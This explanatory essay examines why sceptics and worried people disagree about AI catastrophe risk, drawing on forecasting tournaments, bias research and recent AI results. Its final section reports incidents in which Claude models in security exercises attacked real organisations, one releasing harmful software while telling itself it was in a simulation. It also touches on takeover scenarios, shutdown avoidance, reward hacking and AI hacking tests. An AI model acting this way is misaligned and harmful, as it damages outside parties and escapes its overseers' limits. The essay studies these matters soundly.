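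If 1,000 people hear a five-step case, and each step persuades 80% of those still listening, 328 will be left at the end, all of them believers. They can truthfully say that everyone who has heard the whole case accepts it. If a sceptic objects to any one step, they can also reply that 80% of the people who considered that step were persuaded by it. Yet about two-thirds of the original audience rejected the case. The number of listeners shrinks at each step in the same way that the probability of a conclusion falls with each uncertain premise.

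A weak first step can even reduce the scrutiny that later steps receive. If the first step persuaded only 10% of an audience of 1,000, just 100 people would go on to examine the later steps, and fewer of them would be the sort to find fault with those steps.

Nuño Sempere thinks something like this has happened with AI risk. He has heard enthusiasts say that each newcomer has a different, peculiar reason for rejecting doom, and so must be persuaded individually. We should expect such varied reasons if all the objections were bad but, on Trammell's account, we should also expect them if not all of them were bad. One of Sempere's forecasting colleagues compares this to Christian theology, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents. A neuroscientist or engineer who thinks the risk is below one in a million probably won't spend years in the field arguing against it. Asked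 to explain themselves on the spot, such people might argue poorly, but after years of work their arguments might match the other side's best.

The colleague points out that defenders of evolution also had a ready answer to everything creationists said, and they were right. An unusual scientific theory that later wins acceptance will look the same in its early days. So the filter makes winning arguments weak evidence for a view, but it isn't evidence against the view. Knowing whether people tend to move towards one side as they learn more would be more informative.

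One reader of Trammell's argument said it did not match their own experience. For years they had hesitated to accept AI risk because the case was complicated and a clever speaker might have misled them. They changed their mind over about four years by reading critics, such as the economist Robin Hanson, who seemed not to have understood the main points. Bad replies from able critics are some evidence for a claim, but weaker evidence than they seem if the critics who could have written better replies had lost interest. Another reader noticed that if people dropped out at random, each new counterargument should persuade a good share of the remaining believers. In practice, committed believers in minority views are usually hard to persuade, which suggests that shared biases, as well as chance, brought them together.

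The same filter applies to people with low concern. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone is unlikely to apply for a job at Mechanize, so its employees will seldom hear the best case for danger from a colleague. Sceptics who become worried leave the group, so those who remain can still say that none of them finds the arguments convincing. The machine learning researchers who set the idea aside at the start never reach the later steps of the argument.

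It is harder to say which filter is stronger. The imbalance of effort that Sempere suspected may have shrunk. Barnett and colleagues have written at length on the other side, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book. People who are less worried also need fewer advocates, because they can keep building AI without ever arguing that it is safe.

### Two whole worldviews

The journalist Sigal Samuel, who trained in philosophy, can usually compare an argument with its counterargument and say which is stronger, but she found this oddly difficult with AI. In her Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, she compares the experience to looking at the drawing that seems to be a duck one moment and a rabbit the next, because she could not see both sides at once. While she was reading Yudkowsky and Soares, their case seemed alarmingly convincing,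 but when she turned to people who regard AI as normal technology, she found theirs convincing instead.

Samuel concludes that each camp has its own worldview, by which she means a story that combines basic assumptions, evidence and ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction, and values. Someone who looks only at the finished story may miss a faulty part and so find the whole more plausible than it is. She suggests breaking both stories into their parts.

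Narayanan and Kapoor describe worldviews in much the same way, and add that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Their example is their conversations with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI overtaking people within a few years. When the team asks what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and considers it a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor offer no concrete scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor think detailed scenarios make sense only to someone who already expects a sudden transformation. They expect the future to depend heavily on choices people have yet to make.

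When Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, he treated whether AI could repeatedly improve itself as a central question. They had barely mentioned it, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI. They had also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections. Alexander answered that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected the idea that biology sets the limit of human ability, since people forecast with data, training and tools, including AI.

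This account explains how people can fail to notice a premise they rely on, but it could also become an excuse for not defending anything. *AI is Not Normal Technology* complains that Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and then defend several propositions. Each of those propositions can be true or false on its own, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a reader can consistently accept their view of AI's economic effects and reject their view of its safety. They also report good results from eight to ten moderated conversations with people who disagree with them, where both sides could ask what the other meant. The two camps disagree about facts as well as how to see them, whereas someone who sees the duck and someone who sees the rabbit are looking at the same lines.

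### Explaining why the other side believes it

People are tempted to look for a psychological reason when an opponent rejects something that seems obvious to them. Alexander offers one in his *Book Review*, after asking forgiveness for it. He thinks sceptics really reason that AI risk would change everything if it were true, that it isn't obviously true, and that changing everything would be inconvenient, so it must be false. Few people would say this aloud, he thinks, so they use worse arguments that feel similar.

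He admits that he reasons this way himself about claims that falling sperm counts will soon leave people unable to conceive naturally, or that disappearing insects will make the food chain collapse. He imagines a sceptic saying that he learned about AI in his twenties, when everyone needs a crusade to save the world. On this account, now that he is older, AI already fills that need and a second crusade would be inconvenient, so he looks only briefly into sperm counts before deciding not to worry.

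Sceptics do offer explanations of this kind. Sempere has noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives, often become more worried. He suspects that leading figures there treat high estimates of the risk as the rational ones, so newcomers gain socially by agreeing. Newcomers may also learn more about AI there, and the move alone would not show whether social rewards or new knowledge changed their minds. Nielsen finds that people in both camps change their minds about small points but rarely about the size of the risk, and that many choose a side by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". He doesn't think this is always foolish, because he considers the arguments on both sides weak.

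Experiments suggest that people find such influences much easier to see in others than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. Since Stanford students might be right to think themselves more careful than average, another 30 compared themselves with their classmates. In a separate experiment, pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student who was told they had done well thought the test more valid than their partner did. The students in those 15 pairs then judged how much each person's score had influenced their opinion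 of the test.

| What students rated | Themselves | The other person or group |
|---|---|---|
| Eight biases, compared with the average American (scale of 1 to 9) | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| Eight biases, compared with the average classmate (1 to 9) | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| Influence of the score on opinion of the test, compared with their partner (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 4.30 |

The students did, however, rate themselves as no less prone than their classmates to putting things off, fearing public speaking and underestimating how long work will take. People generally notice these faults in themselves eventually, but a biased judgement feels the same to them as an unbiased one.

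Telling people about a bias did not help much either. In another study by Pronin and colleagues, 79 of 91 students (87%) rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on a set of traits including dependability and selfishness. They then read that most people do this, and said how an accurate, objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, only 24% thought it would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves, while 63% thought it would rate them the same and 13% thought it would rate them more favorably.

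These were small groups, mostly of students at one university, and none of the questions concerned AI. But *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites later studies that found the same tendency, including in children. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two main causes besides the wish to think well of oneself. First, people look inward for signs of bias, although it usually works unconsciously. Second, they believe they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who sees it differently must be biased. The second cause could also make a camp's own case look short, because people do not list something as a premise if they think they can simply see it.

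Someone in either camp who feels that only the other side is biased would probably feel that way whether or not they were right, so the feeling isn't evidence for either side. Correctly explaining how someone came to hold a belief also doesn't show that the belief is false. AI may be dangerous even if Alexander took up AI risk because he was in his twenties and wanted a cause, and the danger may be small even if sceptics find it inconvenient.

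Motives matter most when someone has to take another person's word. If a car dealer would praise a car whatever its condition, the praise gives a buyer no information, so the buyer should ignore it rather than conclude that the car is bad. If the dealer lets the buyer look under the bonnet, the buyer can check the engine without asking why the dealer wants the sale.

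## What supervised debate and scored forecasts have shown

People who distrust each other's motives can still argue under supervision, or compare their forecasts with what later happens. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has organised both. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to answer questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament ran for four months in four stages, and encouraged people to be accurate and to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

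Participants hardly persuaded one another about AI. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some readers, including Alexander, suspected that many participants were new to the main arguments and had too little time to absorb them. The institute therefore set up a smaller project with more time for argument.

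### Eight weeks of argument

For this project, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people, all recommended or approved by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

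They had to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world's annual output stayed below $1 trillion. A future in which AI ruled over billions of living people would not count.

The project ran from April to May 2023. The sceptics first read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for AI, and most of them later questioned AI risk specialists in three seminars. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent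 31.

| Estimated chance of existential catastrophe | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six people in the concerned group moved towards the sceptics by lowering their estimates, and nobody in it raised one, but only one of the six mentioned a reason that might have come from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Three said they had changed their minds because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. The AI model GPT-4 had just come out, and that attention would have grown without the project. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell outside the definition.

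The strict definition does not explain the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the outcome looked bad for the concerned group, writing that an argument's failure to move intelligent people with good forecasting records is an extremely strong sign that it is too weak. This evidence would be stronger if the organisers had chosen the forecasters at random, but they chose people who were still below 1% after four months in the tournament, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. The concerned group was also chosen for its views, so its failure to come down to 1% is equally weak evidence against the sceptics' arguments. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's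 *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about the limits of this kind of collaboration.

### What each group said about long arguments

At the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Several sceptics answered that extinction would take many steps, most of them improbable, and three named this as their main disagreement with the other group. A member of the concerned group, called Yael in the study, summarised the same argument as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and gave "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as the best argument for the concerned side.

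Another concerned participant used the term "default-success" for multiplying the steps to extinction and "default-failure" for multiplying the steps to survival. The project did not try to establish which steps on either side were necessary.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups understood each other, because each group's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched what the other side said. A reader found an exception in the claim that survival needs many things to go right, which came first among the concerned group's arguments but was missing from the sceptics' summary. The sceptics may have overlooked the charge that mirrors their own. The evidence is thin, since Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one survey answer making the claim, Yael's three words, although at least two other concerned participants made the same point during the project.

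The groups also disagreed about whether the case for danger was a long one. A sceptic known as Blake distrusted the whole "logic train" and said that theories usually fail when they meet reality, unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics. A concerned participant replied in the survey that the case "just isn't that hard to understand". In this person's version, people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they do not know how to control what it would want.

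Readers of the results argued about why the concerned group trusted many-step arguments more. One thought the group's position required such arguments, because nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone. A sceptic can point to that historical record, whereas someone who expects a break with it bears the burden of proof and has to explain how the break would happen. Another accepted this but said it did not make such arguments more reliable, since long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. A third asked whether the concerned group also trusted many-step arguments on other subjects, since trusting them only about AI would look like special pleading. The study did not test this, and Rosenberg and colleagues list it as a question for later research, along with whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately.

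### The search for cruxes

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before the end of 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and what chance of catastrophe they would give if it happened.

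The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The median concerned participant put the probability at 25% and the median sceptic at 1%. Yet learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

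Blake and Yael were the typical pair. If METR found these abilities, Blake's estimate would barely move from 0.2%, while Yael's would rise from 22.9% to 30.5%, so they would be further apart. If METR did not find them, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, which would bring the two closer. The gap shrinks on average because both thought METR was more likely not to find them.

No crux, however well worded, could have been expected to move the sceptics very far. A person's present estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. Someone who now says 0.1% therefore cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later saying 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already makes 0.1%.

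For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people that group already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. For the typical pair of a concerned participant and a sceptic, learning the answer to this question would widen the gap between their estimates by about 10% on average. A theoretical solution to alignment that most experts accepted would lower the concerned group's estimate to 2%, but would not change the median sceptic's.

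The sceptics were more interested in demonstrations. Two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first, would raise their median estimate to 1.3%. Such figures are rough, as the concerned group's answers to the same question show. Its median estimate if the disasters happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought, well above its usual level. After an hour the median was 17%, below the usual level, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

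The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

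These are medians, so the periods need not add up to the total. Both groups also thought AI would probably outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics putting the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Much of their disagreement was thus about timing, which short-range forecasts can test.

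### The tournament's first scores

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about AI results that arrived sooner than most people expected. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
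|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The experts had given each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent, and the general speed of AI progress affected all of them. The combined weight of the evidence is probably much closer to that of a single result.

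On climate technology, both groups erred in the other direction, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual amount was 10,000. Specialists expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

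The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters were no more accurate than if they had simply assumed that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

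The institute then compared forecasters' accuracy with their estimates of the various risks to humanity by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. So neither camp can say that the better forecasters in the tournament agreed with it. The finding does not prove that accuracy is irrelevant to judging AI risk, because few of the 38 questions were about AI and all of them covered less than three years. The comparison could easily have missed a modest connection.

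### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

More forecasts about AI have since come due. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 339 experts answer new questions roughly every month. One member, the writer Benjamin Todd, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with the results up to October 2026.

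| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
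| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress on both tests than most of the others did, and their forecasts were further off than his. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd estimated that what the company heads promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

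The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

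He thinks he made two mistakes. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, when on a steady exponential trend it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may even turn out to be too high.

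Some well-known predictions also expected AI to advance much faster than it did. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success, the Olympiad gold medal, among five settled predictions. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site covers the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and five is a very small sample. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call that prediction slightly early.

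The *AI 2027* scenario, one of the most dramatic, is a better test of high-concern forecasters. Two of the people who wrote it, Lifland and Kokotajlo, had earlier put the risk at 30% and 65% when they reviewed Carlsmith's argument. In February 2026, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and Todd cites a later range of 70–90%. Progress has been slower than in the scenario but faster than most superforecasters expected.

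### From speed to danger

A poor record of predicting the speed of AI progress matters most for people whose low estimates of the risk depend on slow progress. Some of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had estimates of this kind. One said that his view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd century or later, because he expected dangerous AI to take a long time to arrive.

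Suppose a skeptic gives a 10% chance that AI able to defeat humanity will exist by 2100, and a 1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. The risk is 0.1%. If the last few years persuade them to raise the first figure to 90%, the risk rises to 0.9%, still far below the concerned group's 20%. To reach 20%, they would also have to raise the second figure to about 22%, and test scores in mathematics provide little reason to do that.

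The effect is smaller for people who already expected powerful AI. Hanania gave a 35% chance that AI research would stagnate indefinitely. If he lowered that to zero and changed nothing else, his estimate would rise from 12% to about 19%. Superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises already gave an 80% chance that the required systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, so becoming certain of that premise would raise the product of their probabilities by only a quarter.

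The participants in the adversarial collaboration had said in advance that this kind of surprise would not change their views much. One of their questions was whether AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, or another of a few famous open problems, by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics' forecast now looks better. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. If it did not, they would say 0.10% and about 24%, which suggests that the two groups were not divided over whether AI could do mathematics.

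Participants disagreed about whether very rapid economic growth would make catastrophe more likely. The organisers asked about a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. Ten participants said this would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

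Speed can still affect the later steps. If powerful AI arrives in five years instead of fifty, people have less time to solve alignment, pass laws and learn from small accidents. In the example above, a person who raised the second figure from 1% to 5% for this reason would arrive at 4.5%. Anyone who expects engineers to fix AI's faults over successive versions has to explain how they will do it in less time. But rapid progress can also make people act sooner, which is why three members of the concerned group lowered their estimates in the spring of 2023.

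Errors about speed may also be a reason to trust a forecaster less in general. Sempere's method for doubtful concepts works here too. If there is a 90% chance that a sceptic's reasoning is sound and the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is unsound and the risk is 5%, the overall estimate is about 0.6%. Such doubts can change a very low estimate a lot, and superforecasters who gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold medal that came three years later have some reason to doubt their reasoning. But these doubts do not show what the risk would be if the reasoning were unsound. The pace predicted in *AI 2027* gives people who are nearly sure of doom a similar reason for doubt.

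There is little evidence that people who forecast well over short periods can also forecast well as far ahead as 2100. Most research on forecasting skill concerns political questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead still did better than simple historical averages on some types of question, but were much less accurate than they were over short periods.

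More narrowly, the scores show that assuming the world changes slowly, as many sceptics did, has worked badly for predicting AI test results and well for predicting economic output and jobs. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a normal technology. A sceptic can reasonably say that a takeover would be an effect on society, and so would also come slowly. People with high concern would answer that an AI seizing power would not have to wait for companies to adopt it.

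*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, divides the disagreements about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Todd's results settle some factual disputes about how fast AI has improved. The disputes over whether a very capable AI would seek power, and whether people could stop it, are mainly causal. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One of them, also about speed, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The METR question, due at the end of the same year, comes closer to the dispute about control, but it covers only whether AI models are able to avoid being shut down, and a model could have that ability without ever using it against people.

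## Which premises events have tested

An event favours one camp only if the other camp thought it less likely beforehand. The strength of this evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the favoured camp gave the event divided by the probability the other camp gave it. Multiplying a person's earlier odds by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards.

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a 20% chance, and the concerned participants 10%, that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The likelihood ratio is 20% divided by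 10%, or 2 to 1 in favour of the sceptics. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the one that understands AI progress should now give the sceptics a 67% chance of being that group.

One of AI's greatest achievements is therefore mild evidence for the less worried group. It is mainly evidence about who can predict AI's progress in mathematics, because both groups had said that such a result would hardly change their estimates of the danger. Even on mathematics, the Olympiad result in the 2022 tournament had pointed the other way, favouring the specialists over the superforecasters by 3.7 to 1.

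If both sides gave an event the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the event favours neither side, however surprising it was. It is safer to work out the ratio from what people said before the event, because afterwards they easily persuade themselves that they expected whatever happened.

### What each side said would count

In 2025, three of the people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in *Asterisk*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems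 build better AI systems.

*AI 2027* presents strong AGI within the decade as more likely than not. Suppose its forecast was 60% and Narayanan and Kapoor's was 5%. The arrival of strong AGI would then favour the *AI 2027* forecast by 12 to 1. A decade without it would be much weaker evidence, favouring Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast by only about 2.4 to 1 (95% divided by 40%).

Many other results would not distinguish the two views. All five authors thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might beat human experts on every test the leading companies were then using to measure its abilities. They also agreed that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some of them had looked for short-term predictions they strongly disagreed on and were surprised to find none.

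They also agreed that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science". The proofs of 2026 put that forecast in doubt, though Alpöge guided Claude part of the way and a proof needs no experiments. If the proofs qualify, both sides were wrong, but the *AI 2027* side had agreed "only barely", so the error should count less against them.

Predictions about how AI will behave are harder to find. Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about systems weaker than superintelligence. The closest they find is a list of AI misbehaviour, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to "alien drives" and contrast with the theory that it is easy to make AI nice.

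The list is better evidence against the idea that making AI nice is easy than for the idea that AI has alien drives rather than human ones, since people blackmail and cheat too. Barnett and colleagues make the usable prediction that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked). A reader of their essay replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Anyone who holds that view expects much the same from today's systems as Barnett and colleagues do, so today's good behaviour gives little reason to prefer one view over the other.

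### Very capable AI arrives soon

In the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, as Kraus notes, a fictional AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time it finishes training, shortly before it starts to take over the world. A real AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis, and nobody has reported an attempted takeover. This suggests that mathematical ability at that level doesn't by itself lead to a takeover attempt. But Sable needed no mathematician to guide it, so the two systems may not be equally capable.

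In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

In the same week, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier test, on a small, weakly defended network. According to AISI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Zero Energy had stronger defences, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

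Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months building the test. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, about two-fifths of GPT-6 Astra's cost. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". His surprise is useful evidence because he had good reason to follow AI's hacking abilities closely.

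AISI had already raised its estimate of the pace of that progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded that trend.

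The Zero Energy result is limited because the models ran with their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and, through a setup error, started with more access than AISI had intended. Some harder tasks also remain unsolved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

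It is also easy to check whether a proof is correct or a break-in has succeeded, while much other work is harder to check. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model at such easily checked tasks. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought this unlikely. On that assessment, the self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor said would count against their view has not happened yet.

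Outsiders can't fully check how close it is. METR saw a great deal of private information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The joint statement's five authors had all warned that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, and such secrecy would also keep the public from learning which of them was right.

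### How much that changes two earlier estimates

Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises multiply to about 5%. The first two premises are that dangerous systems are possible and affordable, and that people have strong incentives to build them. If recent events made someone certain of both, the other four probabilities, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, would multiply to about 10%. But the evidence doesn't justify certainty about the first premise, which requires a system that both excels at science or hacking and plans with a realistic grasp of power. With 95% for each of the first two premises, the result would be about 9%.

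The superforecasters were already fairly sure of both premises by May 2023, so becoming certain of them would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Carlsmith's answer was about 25 times theirs, and would be about 34 times theirs if he became certain too. Events that make everyone accept a premise can therefore push estimates further apart if the more worried person had doubted it more.

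Hanania's estimate similarly rises from 12% to about 19% if he rules out stagnation in AI research. He also gave a 35% chance that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Models in the Claude family have both proved theorems and broken into computer systems, which is some evidence against that. If he also halved that 35%, his estimate would rise to about 24%.

His five reasons for hope about how AI would behave, such as alignment being fairly trivial, would remain. On his figures, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them is right. A proof about prime numbers is almost no evidence for or against these reasons, since a power-seeking system and a harmless one could find the same proof. It is also almost no evidence for or against Carlsmith's last four premises, which concern how AI systems behave and whether people can stop them.

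### AI systems act against their makers' intentions

Better evidence about behaviour comes from four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In each, a Claude model broke into real organisations' computer systems during a security exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it. The models also lacked the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products.

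Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and that the models would cause harm to complete a narrow task. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between AI agents and no goals beyond the exercise.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers then reran it from various points in the record, changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

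The other models behaved differently. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that they were not, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. It carried on in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that it had permission. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it did not have permission.

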